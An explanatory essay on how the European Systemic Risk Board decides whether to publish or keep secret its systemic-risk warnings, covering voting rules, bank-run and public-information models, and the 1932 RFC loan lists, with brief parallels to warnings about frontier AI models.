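# Publishing or withholding official warnings about systemic risks, from the European Systemic Risk Board to AI

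## The rules by which the ESRB publishes or withholds a warning

An official warning about a systemic risk is a public authority's statement that a danger threatens a whole system, such as a country's banks, and not just one firm within it. The authority has to choose who hears it. Suppose officials discover that one country's banks have lent too much against overpriced houses. If they tell only the finance ministry and the central bank, those two can make the banks hold more capital before anyone panics. They can also ignore the warning, because nobody else knows about it. Telling everyone puts pressure on a slow ministry and lets depositors, home buyers and foreign lenders protect themselves. But the foreign lenders may then withdraw their money for fear that others will, and banks that could have survived the bad mortgages may fail for lack of funding. A similar choice arises when an AI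 model turns out to be good at finding flaws in software, except that a public warning would also reach people who want to exploit the flaws.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch for risks to its financial system as a whole, while other authorities supervise individual banks, insurers and markets. The Board's founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), seats it in Frankfurt and makes the President of the European Central Bank (ECB) its chair. The Board can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot order anyone to act.

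In this law, a systemic risk is a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy and the EU's internal market. The EU's AI Act instead uses the phrase for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of task and that developers can build into many products. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The ESRB, which issued a warning about frontier models in June 2026, uses the term more narrowly, for models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. An AI model falls within the ESRB's remit only through its effects on the financial system, if it could disrupt banks, markets or the infrastructure behind them badly enough to hurt the economy.

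### What a warning can and cannot do

The ESRB can issue recommendations and warnings, but only recommendations require a response. A recommendation sets a date for that response. Under Article 17 of the European Union's regulation, its addressee (the authority or government to which the ESRB formally directs it) must report what it has done and justify anything it has left undone. This is usually called "act or explain". A warning only flags a significant risk, without proposing a remedy or setting a deadline. Article 17 does not cover warnings, so an addressee that does nothing in response to one breaks no rule in that article. The ESRB is responsible for monitoring what happens after a warning, but it has nothing to enforce.

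The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2009), which accompanied the original proposal, gives two reasons for this weakness. The ESRB was to have no legal personality, meaning it would not be a separate entity in law, and a body without legal personality cannot hold binding powers. Commission staff also doubted that binding powers would suit the work. Systemic risk has no numerical target like the one an inflation-targeting central bank uses, so any warning involves uncertainty and some subjective judgement, and the staff did not want to prescribe action on that basis. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) describes the future ESRB as a "reputational" body that would influence policy makers through its moral authority.

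The decision to publish matters a great deal because the ESRB, unlike a supervisor that can fine a bank, needs publicity. Once it has sent a warning, it has little influence beyond its standing with the addressee and the prospect that others will find out.

The ESRB can address a warning only to the public bodies listed in Article 16: the EU itself, Member States, national supervisors, and the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. A 2019 amendment added more, including the ECB in its role as a bank supervisor. The list includes no private companies. The Commission's staff had considered letting the ESRB warn individual financial institutions directly, but the legislators did not adopt this option. A bank or an AI developer would therefore learn of a warning that concerns it from a supervisor or when the warning is published.

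### From adoption to publication

Under Article 3(2)(c) of the European Union's regulation, the ESRB issues a warning when it deems a systemic risk significant, and publishes the warning "where appropriate". The General Board, the ESRB's governing body, decides separately whether to issue a warning and whether to publish it. A warning that the Board issues but does not decide to publish stays secret.

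Once the Board has adopted a warning, the ESRB sends it to the addressees. Under Article 16(3), it sends copies at the same time, subject to strict confidentiality, to the European Parliament, the Council (where the ministers of the Member States sit), the Commission and the ESAs. If the warning isn't being published, the Board must also, where appropriate, insist on a confidentiality agreement. As first published, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) listed only the Council and the Commission in its recitals (the numbered reasons at the start), plus the ESAs when the addressee was a national supervisor. The 2019 amendment added the Parliament.

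Under Article 18, the Board decides case by case whether to publish a warning. It must first inform the Council, early enough for the Council to react. The article does not set a number of days or give the Council a veto. Ministers can use the time to prepare a measure or a public answer, but they can also use it to argue against publication. That possibility is in some tension with Article 7, which forbids governments and EU institutions to try to influence the Board's members. It is hard to see where a legitimate reaction ends and influence begins, particularly when the government reacting is the one the Board wants to warn in public.

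If the Board votes to publish a warning, it must tell the addressees beforehand, and they have the right to publish their own views and reasoning in response. A government that thinks the ESRB has misread its housing market, for example, can say so and give figures. Article 18 sets no deadline for publication, and the Board has several times let weeks or months pass between adopting a warning and publishing it.

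When the Board decides not to publish a warning, Article 18(4) requires the addressees and, where appropriate, the Parliament, the Council and the ESAs to take all necessary measures to keep it confidential. The Board's meetings are also confidential. Its annual report has to include what the Board has decided to make public under Article 18, but need not include what it withheld. Outside scrutiny comes mainly through confidential talks, held at least twice a year, between the Chair of the ESRB and the chair and vice-chairs of the Parliament's economic committee. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether secret warnings work. They can study the warnings that the ESRB eventually published, but these may be unrepresentative, since secret warnings that succeeded and secret warnings that addressees ignored could both be missing.

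If the ESRB determines that an emergency situation may arise, as defined in the laws that govern the ESAs, it issues a confidential warning to the Council under Article 3(2)(e), together with an assessment. The Council uses these to consider whether to adopt a decision, addressed to the ESAs, that formally declares an emergency. The EU's legislators added in recital 22 that protecting confidentiality during this process is of the utmost importance. Nothing in the wording expressly stops the ESRB from also adopting and publishing an ordinary warning about the same danger. But the legislators treated the hours or days before a crisis as the time when publicity does most harm, presumably because no remedy is in place yet and frightened creditors can act before ministers do.

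### The votes

Article 6 of the European Union's regulation gives 37 people one vote each: the President and Vice-President of the ECB, the 27 governors of the national central banks (some countries may send a representative of another authority instead), a representative of the Commission, the chairs of the three ESAs, the chair and two vice-chairs of the ESRB's scientific committee, and the chair of its technical committee.

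The Board needs a quorum of two-thirds of these 37 members, or 25, to take any vote. A simple majority of the members present can adopt a warning, so 13 votes are enough when 25 attend. Publishing the warning requires two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 25 vote, that means 17 votes, so nine members can block publication even if the other 16 favor it.

| Voting members present, all voting | Votes needed to adopt a warning | Votes needed to publish it | Votes that can keep it secret |
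|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (full attendance) | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| 25 (ordinary quorum) | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| 13 (one-third quorum, extraordinary meeting) | 7 | Board may not decide | not applicable |

The two majorities are worded differently, which matters when members abstain. Adoption requires a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Publication requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and an abstention is usually not counted as a vote cast. If 13 of 25 members vote to publish and the other 12 vote no, the warning stays secret. If six of those 12 abstain instead, 13 of the 19 votes cast are in favour, just over two-thirds, and the warning is published. A member with mild doubts who abstains rather than voting no therefore makes publication easier.

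The bottom row of the table comes from Article 10(4). If too few members attend a meeting, the Chair may call an extraordinary meeting, where a third of the members, 13 people, can take decisions. Seven of them can adopt a warning, but they cannot publish it, because under Article 18(1) a two-thirds quorum always applies to publication. (Article 18(1) refers here to Article 10(3), which deals with majorities, instead of the quorum rule in Article 10(4). This looks like a slip, and the word "always" leaves little doubt about the result.) An extraordinary meeting with at least 25 members may publish in the normal way.

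That safeguard was missing from the European Commission's draft, which would have let an extraordinary meeting decide without any quorum. In principle, a handful of members could have published a warning. The Parliament and the Council added the one-third quorum and the stricter rule for publication. They also added advance notice to the Council, the addressees' right of reply and the confidential emergency warning, and raised the majority for adopting a recommendation to two-thirds. As a result, the Board needs fewer votes to issue an unpublished warning than to put more pressure on the addressee by recommending a remedy or publishing the warning.

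The people who cast these votes are often those a warning would embarrass. In its formal opinion on the draft, the European Central Bank (2009) counted 29 central bankers among the 33 voting members then planned, and wanted the smaller committee that prepares the Board's meetings to reflect that balance. The Freiburg think tank CEP worried about the balance in its policy brief *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* (2009), because central banks in 15 of the 27 Member States also helped supervise individual banks, so governors might have to issue warnings to themselves. According to the European Commission's summary of replies to the public consultation, International Monetary Fund staff were similarly concerned that likely recipients of warnings would form a majority of the Board.

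Both complaints were about whether such a Board would adopt clear warnings at all. The vote on publication makes the problem worse, because a minority can block it. When a warning is addressed to one country, only one governor out of 37 members has a conflict of interest. A general warning about the whole system gives nearly every authority on the Board a conflict, even though there is probably the least reason to keep such a warning secret, since it singles nobody out. Members may not act on the conflict, and the ESRB did publish its general warning of September 2022.

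### Why the legislators left the choice open

In recital 21 of the final law, the European Union's legislators justified publication by writing that "public disclosure can help to foster compliance" with recommendations in certain circumstances. The recital covers only recommendations, and its reasoning applies less well to warnings. Readers can check whether the addressee of a recommendation has complied, but a warning contains nothing to comply with. Publishing a warning can create a general demand that the authorities do something, which puts weaker pressure on them and is much harder to verify that they have met.

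The reasons against publishing appear only in the drafts. In the impact assessment, European Commission staff listed among the problems to solve in designing the ESRB that a warning might help trigger a crisis through the reaction it provoked. They then compared four policies: keeping every warning confidential, publishing every warning, publishing according to principles fixed in advance, and deciding each time.

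The staff argued that permanent secrecy would leave the ESRB little known and make its warnings less credible, while automatic publication could itself destabilise the financial system. They saw more merit in principles fixed in advance. The ESRB might, for instance, publish general warnings as a rule, to raise awareness, and keep targeted ones confidential, to avoid panic. Everyone would know what to expect, and an addressee would have a reason to deal with the problem early. But fixed principles might force the Board to publish, or to stay silent, at the wrong moment, so the staff preferred that it decide case by case. On effectiveness, they gave case-by-case decisions two plus signs, fixed principles one, permanent secrecy (the baseline) a zero, and automatic publication a minus.

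These scores are judgements. In the passage defending them, the staff cited no published warning that had set off a run and no confidential warning that had worked. The public consultation provided little evidence either. It drew 98 replies, 66 of them from the financial industry. Some industry respondents wanted warnings to stay confidential, while one trade union wanted the ESRB to publish all of them.

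The staff also envisaged that a warning would be confidential by default and that the Board could publish it later if the addressee responded poorly. The threat of publicity would put some pressure on the addressee before publication. This is attractive, but it has a drawback that the staff did not discuss there. If people come to expect the ESRB to publish mainly when private persuasion has failed, they will infer from publication both that a danger exists and that the responsible authority has not dealt with it. The same text would alarm them less if the ESRB published warnings routinely. Article 18 as it stands does not commit the Board to this approach, and the Board can publish a warning immediately, before the addressee has had a chance to respond.

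In two sentences of the memorandum to its proposal, the European Commission wrote that publishing a warning may increase the pressure for prompt corrective action but may also trigger adverse reactions in financial markets. It concluded that the Board should decide case by case, keeping warnings secret unless two-thirds of the votes favoured publication. The European Central Bank supported the draft articles on warnings and their publication. It objected that warnings might have to reach their addressees by an indirect route, which would take time and reduce credibility. None of the ten numbered observations in its opinion is about how markets might respond to a published warning.

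The most interesting argument for secrecy came from outside. CEP thought warnings should normally be non-public, because analysts can be rigorous only if they don't have to consider how the capital market will interpret their words. An authority that writes for the public may soften its warnings, which would leave the addressees with worse warnings too. This concern is separate from the fear of causing panic. The argument is a good one, but the law as adopted secures only part of the benefit, because whoever drafts an ESRB warning doesn't yet know whether the Board will publish it, and a cautious drafter will write as if it might. CEP also doubted that confidential warnings would stay confidential, and each addition to the list of recipients since then has made that doubt slightly more justified.

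### Four things a warning can reveal

A warning can reveal up to four things: that a risk exists, who carries it, how the harm would happen, and what to do about it. These help and hurt different people, and an authority can often release one without the rest. Article 18, however, is written as though "a warning" were one piece of information to publish or withhold.

The least an authority can disclose is that a risk exists. The European Union's regulation requires the ESRB to develop a colour code, a very compact way to show levels of risk, and to use it in warnings where appropriate. How much alarm such a disclosure causes depends mostly on what people already knew. For example, a warning that energy prices threaten borrowers adds little new information during an energy crisis.

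Naming who carries the risk is more delicate. It concentrates pressure on one government or firm, but it also brings stigma, the loss of trust or funding that follows when an authority singles somebody out. The ESRB's rules protect banks much more than countries. Article 8 bars the ESRB's members and staff from divulging confidential information in a form that identifies individual financial institutions, with some exceptions. But if a published warning is addressed to a single Member State, the address itself identifies the country.

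Readers need to know how the harm would happen to judge whether a warning is right. Without that explanation, outside economists and banks that want to know whether they are exposed have to take the ESRB's word for it. But the explanation can also help someone cause the harm or profit from it. Philosophers and security researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. In finance the hazard is usually modest, since describing a fall in house prices does not enable anyone to cause one. The hazard can be greater with a flaw in widely used software, because the description may give an attacker most of what they need.

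In the ESRB's system, advice on what to do belongs in a recommendation. Millions of people can therefore learn of a danger from a published warning without being told how to respond, and they will do whatever they can. A finance minister can draft a law, and a depositor can take her money out of the bank.

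## How a public warning can cause or prevent a panic

A depositor who withdraws her money after reading a warning may be acting sensibly, even if the bank could have paid everybody in the end. The standard explanation comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). In its model, a bank takes deposits that people can withdraw at any time and puts the money into investments that pay well only if held to the end. Some depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The bank's promise of a decent payment on demand therefore benefits everyone, but it also makes the bank vulnerable to runs.

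Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people deposit 1 each. The bank's investments return 1.5 for every 1 after two periods, but only the original 1 if the bank cashes them in after one. The bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws after one period, and those who wait share whatever is left. If only the 25 people who need money early withdraw, the bank pays them 27.5. The remaining 72.5 grows to 108.75, and the 75 who waited get 1.45 each. If all 100 withdraw early, the bank has only 100 to meet claims of 110, so it pays about the first 90 people in the queue and the rest get nothing. A patient depositor is therefore better off waiting if she expects fewer than about 73 people to withdraw, and joining the queue if she expects more.

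Calm and panic are both equilibria here, because in each one every depositor makes the best choice given what she expects the others to do. The bank has no bad loans and its investments carry no risk, so the panic is self-fulfilling: the bank fails only because people expect it to. Diamond and Dybvig thought almost anything that everyone can see might tip depositors from calm into panic, and their examples include a bad earnings report, a run on another bank and "a negative government forecast". An ESRB warning would fit on that list. Lenders to a company can also run. If it borrows through very short-term bonds, each lender may refuse to renew for fear that the others will refuse.

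The Diamond-Dybvig model doesn't give the probability of a bank run, so an authority can't use it to estimate how much a warning would raise that probability. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005), Goldstein and Pauzner modified the model so that the state of the economy determines whether a run occurs, which let them calculate how likely one is.

### When a warning starts a run

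ESRB warnings concern real dangers, so a more useful example is one in which the bank can also fail without a panic. Suppose a creditor who withdraws gets 1, and a creditor who stays gets 1.1 if the bank survives and 0.5 if it fails. If p is the chance of survival, the expected payoff from staying is 1.1p + 0.5(1 − p), which is better than withdrawing only if p is above about 83%.

Suppose all the creditors believe the bank is 95% likely to survive. A warning that lowers their estimate to 90% changes nobody's decision, because staying is still worth 1.04. A warning that lowers it to 80% makes staying worth only 0.98, so everyone withdraws. Their withdrawals then cause a bank that had an 80% chance of surviving to fail.

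If a backstop (money or guarantees ready to cover losses) raises the payment from a failed bank to 0.95, depositors do better by staying whenever the bank has more than a 33% chance of surviving. The warning that started a run without the backstop is then harmless.

A creditor would also consider whether the others will run. If the percentages above are the bank's chances of survival when nobody runs, and a run always brings the bank down, she can work out how likely a run must be for her to leave.

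| Situation | Survival if nobody runs | Value of staying if nobody runs | Chance of a run at which she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 1.07 | 12% |
| Mild warning | 90% | 1.04 | 7% |
| Severe warning | 80% | 0.98 | leaves in any case |
| Severe warning with backstop | 80% | 1.07 | 58% |

The mild warning changed no decisions, but it reduced the bank's margin of safety. Before the warning, creditors would have ignored a rumour that made a run seem 10% likely, but now the same rumour would lead them all to withdraw their money.

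A payment of 0.95 also doesn't prevent every run, since a creditor who is certain that everyone else will run still prefers 1. Under Diamond and Dybvig's deposit insurance, the government guarantees the promised payment and can raise taxes to honour it, so a patient depositor does better by waiting whatever the others do. If everyone knows roughly how many people will need money early, nobody runs and the government never has to pay. Diamond and Dybvig also considered letting the bank suspend withdrawals after a certain number. This stops runs too, but when early needs are unpredictable, it can keep money from people who need it early.

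A backstop can prevent a panic only if creditors believe in it. A central bank that can choose whether to lend to a troubled bank offers less protection than a binding guarantee, because creditors can run if they merely suspect it won't lend. Diamond and Dybvig blamed the US Federal Reserve for allowing too little lending of this kind in the 1930s.

A public statement can also stop a run. If rumours have pushed the shared belief down to 80%, and an authority that people trust publishes evidence for 90%, creditors stay. Disclosure can help in another way when lenders refuse to lend to any bank because they know some are weak but can't tell which. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models a government that chooses how accurately to reveal which banks are weak. Accurate disclosure lets the strong banks borrow again but may set off runs on the weak ones. A government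 that can afford to guarantee deposits can take that risk. It may spend less on rescues, on average, than a poorer government that keeps quiet to avoid runs and has to subsidise lending instead.

The ESRB can publish a warning, but the money that would keep the warning from causing a panic belongs to governments and central banks, including some that the ESRB may be warning.

### Why people give public warnings too much weight

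Creditors usually know something about a bank before an authority speaks. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) modeled how people combine such private knowledge with a public announcement when they care about both the truth and what everyone else will do. They took the idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a beauty contest in which judges win by guessing what the other judges will prefer. The model has only one equilibrium, so it can't produce a run, but it helps show how strongly people react to public news and how much harm errors in that news do.

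Each person picks a number, which could be the price she would pay for a bank's bonds. She wants it to be close to the true value and also close to the numbers other people pick. The importance of matching other people is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal of the true value, and each person also sees a private signal of her own. Both contain random errors, and a signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α and a private signal has precision β, someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β). In equilibrium people give it more:

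weight on the public signal = α / [α + β(1 − r)]

If the two precisions are equal and r is 0.75, the public signal gets a weight of 80% when it deserves 50%.

The extra weight comes from guesses about other people's guesses. If the public and private signals are equally precise, I give the public signal half the weight when I estimate the bond's value. When I estimate everyone else's average estimate, I give it three-quarters, because I know they have all seen the public signal but I don't know what each has seen privately. When I estimate what they think the others think, I give it seven-eighths. Everyone in the model is acting rationally. A creditor who privately knows that her bank is fine may still withdraw her money because she has read a gloomy report and knows that everyone else has too.

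Morris and Shin measured welfare by how close people's choices come to the truth, since in the guessing contest one person's gain is another's loss. More precise private information always raises welfare. More precise public information lowers it if

α / β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

which is possible only if r is above one-half, so that people care more about matching each other than about being right. When a poor public signal improves slightly, people rely on it a good deal more. Errors in private signals tend to cancel out across a crowd, but an error in the public signal pushes everyone the same way. As a practical example, Morris and Shin mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly reporting of its trade balance because the monthly figures seemed to be making financial markets too volatile.

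Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, reached a similar result for a wider class of economies. Where one person's action makes the same action more attractive to others, people respond more to public information and the economy as a whole becomes more volatile. The effect reverses if people want to do the opposite of what others do. In that version of Morris and Shin's model, people rely too heavily on their private information. A warning is therefore more likely to cause an overreaction among creditors who want to withdraw before others do than among bargain hunters who want to buy what others are selling.

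Many people took Morris and Shin's result as an argument for official reticence. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the condition almost never holds, even in their own model. The right-hand side is largest when r is 0.75, and even then it is only one-eighth. More precise public information can therefore do harm only if the authority's signal is less than one-eighth as precise as that of a single private person. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any individual does. The formulas give these results for r = 0.75:

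| Public precision as a share of private precision | Weight the public signal deserves | Weight it gets | Average loss (no public signal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| One-half | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

As the public signal becomes more precise, the loss grows until the signal is one-eighth as precise as a private one, then shrinks. But an authority does better by speaking than by staying silent only if its signal is more than half as precise as a private one.

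Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that publishing is better than silence only if the public signal is at least 2r − 1 times as precise as a private one, and that this minimum can be high. If r is 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise. They also pointed out that the authority and the market may share a mistaken conventional wisdom. A public signal that repeats the mistake can then do more harm than a cruder one that doesn't. Svensson had looked at an earlier version of this example and found that publishing the central bank's best estimate still raised welfare with numbers he considered sensible.

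Svensson's argument seems stronger for most of the risks the ESRB deals with, because the central banks and supervisors on its Board can see across the whole financial system and no single lender can. They would have less of an advantage in warning about a new technology that private firms understand better than they do. But his reply does not address the fear of runs, because the welfare measure counts only errors of judgement, not bank failures. An accurate warning could improve everyone's estimate and still push creditors below the 83% threshold at which they leave.

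### Leaks and silence

Withholding a warning removes the danger of panic only if the warning stays secret. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues thought governments would probably find it hard to conceal the results of bank stress tests, and that the surest way to keep such information from the public is not to produce it. The ESRB can't do that, because its job is to produce such information.

A leak can do more harm than publication. Readers learn both that there is a danger and that officials wanted to hide it. They may see the most alarming sentence without the explanation around it, and the addressee has no reply ready. An authority that publishes can wait until a government has a guarantee to announce on the same day, but it can't choose the day of a leak. Leaks are also unfair because, in Diamond and Dybvig's queue, a creditor with a contact at the ministry gets paid in full while one who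 reads the news the next morning may get nothing.

Silence can also alarm people who know that secret warnings exist, depending on which warnings they think the authority withholds. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe danger, a 30% chance of a mild one and a 60% chance of none. If the authority publishes all its warnings, silence means there is no danger. If it publishes the mild warnings but hides the severe ones for fear of panic, silence rules out only a mild danger, and the chance of a severe one rises from 10% to about 14%. The ESRB's rules somewhat resemble the second policy, because they make emergency warnings to the Council confidential. An outsider who understands those rules would therefore not be very reassured by a week without public warnings during a crisis.

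The decision to publish can also signal trouble. *Transparency in the Financial System*, by Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, models a regulator that knows more than the public about banks that must keep renewing their borrowing. Disclosing information about individual banks makes the system more stable in a crisis and less stable in normal times. The regulator would therefore like to disclose more in a crisis, but people then read the disclosure as a sign of one. This tempts the regulator to withhold information when disclosure would help most, and the resulting secrecy can make a systemic crisis more likely. Carré (2019), in *Disclosures, Rollover Risk, and Debt Runs*, also found that opacity makes runs less likely only when fundamentals are strong.

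Both results seem to favor disclosing information about individual banks in a crisis. When creditors are already fleeing every bank, showing them which banks are sound can save those banks. A general warning that the whole system is in danger does not identify the sound banks, so it cannot save them in this way.

### An alert promised in advance

Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, found a way to make the absence of a warning reassuring. Their simplest model has two creditors and a bank that may be doomed, sound or fragile. A fragile bank survives only if neither creditor withdraws. A creditor who withdraws at once gets 1, while a creditor who never withdraws gets 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. A creditor who waits before withdrawing loses a small amount, c, if the bank fails.

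The authority can promise to sound an alert at a set time soon after the start, but only if failure has become inevitable by then, either because the bank was doomed from the start or because it was fragile and somebody's early withdrawal brought it down. This works better than announcing at the start that the bank isn't doomed, which doesn't prevent panic because the bank may still be fragile and each creditor may still fear that the other will leave.

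A creditor who means to withdraw regardless of the alert will do so immediately, since waiting can only cost her money. Anyone who waits must therefore be planning to follow the alert. In the worst case, the other creditor has already left, and the one who waited gets 2 if the bank is sound. Otherwise she withdraws late and gets 1 − c. If the chance of a sound bank is 10% and c is 0.05, waiting is worth at least 1.055, compared with 1 for leaving now. Both creditors therefore wait, and if the bank isn't doomed, no alert comes and neither withdraws.

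This works only if waiting costs little (in this example c has to be below 0.11) and the creditors trust the authority to keep its promise. They must also think that the bank might be sound and that it might be doomed. If the authority tries to help by ruling out a doomed bank at the start, it removes part of that doubt and the panic can return.

Unlike Basak and Zhou's alert, ESRB warnings follow no timetable, so a creditor has no fixed moment to wait for. Their alert also comes only when failure is certain, which is too late for a finance minister to prevent it. An authority could use such an alert to calm creditors during a crisis, but it would still need ordinary warnings to get governments to act before one.

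### False alarms and successful warnings

Repeated warnings can become less effective even if each one was reasonable. Suppose a serious danger is present in one year out of ten, and an authority warns in 90% of the dangerous years and 10% of the safe ones. Half of its warnings are then correct. If it starts warning in 30% of the safe years, only a quarter are correct, and a minister who knows this will give each warning less attention.

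False alarms that teach ministers to discount warnings should also make panic less likely, since creditors can learn to discount them too. But creditors may discount them less. A minister who ignores a false alarm avoids passing an unpopular law, while a creditor with money in a bank may still withdraw it because doing so costs little and staying is risky. The authority would then lose its influence over governments before it stopped frightening markets. Morris and Shin worried about the damage from a single mistaken disclosure that everyone takes seriously. An authority could plausibly cause such damage with its early mistakes and later find that nobody listens.

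A warning that works is hard to tell apart from a false alarm. If a government responds to a warning by making banks hold more capital, and house prices then fall without a banking crisis, the record contains a warning followed by no crisis. If five out of ten warnings concern crises that would otherwise have happened, and the authorities prevent four of those, a simple count gives one correct warning and nine false ones. Deposit insurance can look unnecessary for the same reason, because a guarantee that prevents runs may never pay out.

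A warning that causes a panic, however, looks accurate. The bank in the example above had an 80% chance of surviving before the warning set off the panic that emptied it, but anyone checking the record later will see a warning followed by a failure. Judging warnings by whether a crisis followed would therefore favour those that did the most harm. To judge them fairly, researchers would have to examine how the addressees responded and how similar banks fared without a warning.

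### A break-even rule

An authority can still make a rough calculation before it publishes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis that would cause losses of 100, and preventive action would certainly avert it. If publishing a warning raises the chance of that action by 20 percentage points, it reduces expected losses by 0.20 × 0.10 × 100 = 2. If a panic would also cause losses of 100, publishing is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a panic by less than two percentage points.

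The acceptable increase in panic risk depends heavily on the assumptions. If the crisis is 30% likely, publication can add up to six percentage points to the chance of a panic and still be worthwhile. If preventive action works only half the time, publication can add only one point. A backstop that reduces the cost of a panic to 25 raises the limit to eight points and also makes a panic less likely. A secret warning can leak and cause a panic too, so the rule should compare the risk of publishing with the risk of secrecy. If a secret warning has a 1% chance of leaking and causing a panic, publication breaks even at a 3% chance of causing one.

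The rule leaves out the losses that preventive action can cause. Making banks hold more capital may reduce lending, which harms the country whether or not a crisis was coming. If acting causes a loss of 5, a 20-percentage-point higher chance of action adds an expected loss of 1, which cancels half the gain. The rule also understates the benefit of publishing, because it leaves out people who use a warning to protect themselves, such as a family that decides against buying an overpriced house. Finally, it adds up gains and losses without accounting for who bears them, though one country may suffer the panic while its neighbours benefit from the warning.

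The rule also ignores the effect on later warnings. If the authority publishes a warning and nothing happens, the next one may be less credible, while withholding a warning may make the authority's next silence more worrying. The rule also assumes that the authority must publish all of a warning or none of it, and that a panic does the same damage whenever it happens. But a run on a bank that was already about to fail does less damage than one that destroys a healthy bank.

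The main difficulty is that someone has to estimate the numbers. If one official thinks publication would raise the risk of a panic by one percentage point and a colleague thinks it would raise it by three, the first should publish and the second should refuse. Evidence available before the event probably couldn't show which of them is right.

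## Naming banks: the 1932 loan lists and the stress tests of 2009 and 2010

Economists have tried to measure the harm from publicity by studying episodes in which the public suddenly learned which banks were in trouble. One of the most useful episodes occurred in 1932, when an American official published the names of banks that had secretly borrowed from the government.

### The lists of 1932 and 1933

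Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) in January 1932 to lend to banks and other firms during the Great Depression. The Federal Reserve already lent to banks through its discount window, which offers short-term loans against collateral, but only 39% of American banks were eligible to use it. The RFC charged more than the Federal Reserve but lent for longer and was less strict about collateral. Anbil and Vossmeyer recount in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (2017) that the RFC guarded its borrowers' names so closely that it sent messages to its local agencies in code. By mid-1933, 44% of American banks had received RFC loans.

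In July 1932, Congress widened the powers of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and added a last-minute clause that required the agency to report the names of new borrowers to Congress every month. President Hoover planned to veto the bill over this clause, until the Senate majority leader assured him that no names would be released without congressional approval. The clerks of the two chambers were supposed to hold the reports until Congress met again in December. But on 22 August, South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first report, and the *New York Times* printed it. Trimble released four more, the last on 26 January 1933.

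The first list covered loans that the RFC had authorised between 21 and 31 July, so a bank that got its loan on 20 July was not named in the newspaper that August. Researchers can therefore learn about the effect of publicity by comparing named and unnamed banks that had all gone to the RFC for help, since the date of the loan determined which of them the public heard about. Comparing emergency borrowers with banks that didn't borrow would reveal little about publicity, because the borrowers were probably weaker to begin with.

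Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks than from borrowers left off the lists. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites a 2015 draft of Anbil's work, which estimated that being listed reduced a bank's ratio of deposits to assets by 5–7%. Deposits themselves may have fallen by more than this. Suppose a bank with 100 in assets and 70 in deposits sells assets to pay out 10. It then has 90 in assets and 60 in deposits, so its deposits have fallen by 14% but its ratio by only about 5%. If it had borrowed the 10 instead, the ratio would also have fallen by 14%.

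Anbil and Vossmeyer studied the aftermath in the Federal Reserve's Atlanta district, where they could see who had borrowed from each lender. They compared the 55 named banks with banks that borrowed only from the discount window and stayed anonymous. Relative to the anonymous banks, the named banks' loan portfolios shrank by 15.3 percentage points and their bond holdings by 9.8 points. Named banks were also 52% more likely to borrow from the RFC again, presumably because they needed to replace lost deposits and their borrowing was already public.

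Publication may have done more harm by deterring banks that had not yet asked for help. In five states, Vossmeyer counted an average of 3.45 new applicants a day before the first list and 0.60 a day between the list and the introduction of federal deposit insurance. The RFC's total workload hardly changed, because earlier borrowers kept coming back. The RFC also wasn't rejecting a larger share of applications, so fear of rejection does not explain the drop. Vossmeyer estimated that the disclosures raised the probability of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points. Some of the drop may have had another cause, since a bank can be a new applicant only once and many of those that most needed help had already applied by August.

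In a later paper, *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019) found that only weaker banks with smaller cushions of liquid assets kept borrowing from the RFC, while stronger ones went to the confidential lender. All sorts of banks had borrowed from the RFC before August 1932, but afterward a loan from it was a real sign of weakness, so depositors had better reason to worry about the next bank named in the newspaper.

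### How much the lists can prove

The comparison is most reliable for the first list. Later lists also covered RFC loans of more than $100,000 made between February and 20 July, so the borrowers never named were those with small, early loans. They may have differed from the named banks in ways that mattered to depositors. Banks that applied after 22 August did so even though they knew they might be named, probably because they were desperate. Even for the first list, the comparison works only if banks that borrowed in late July were much like those that had borrowed a few weeks earlier.

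Researchers also disagree about the effect. According to Vossmeyer, the economist Joseph Mason studied members of the Federal Reserve System and found that publication had positive effects. Depositors could see from a list that a bank had obtained money, which may explain this finding. The working-paper version of Anbil's study, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), reported that stigma faded for banks on the early lists after later lists named others. The published article's abstract omits this result, so the result deserves less weight than the main finding.

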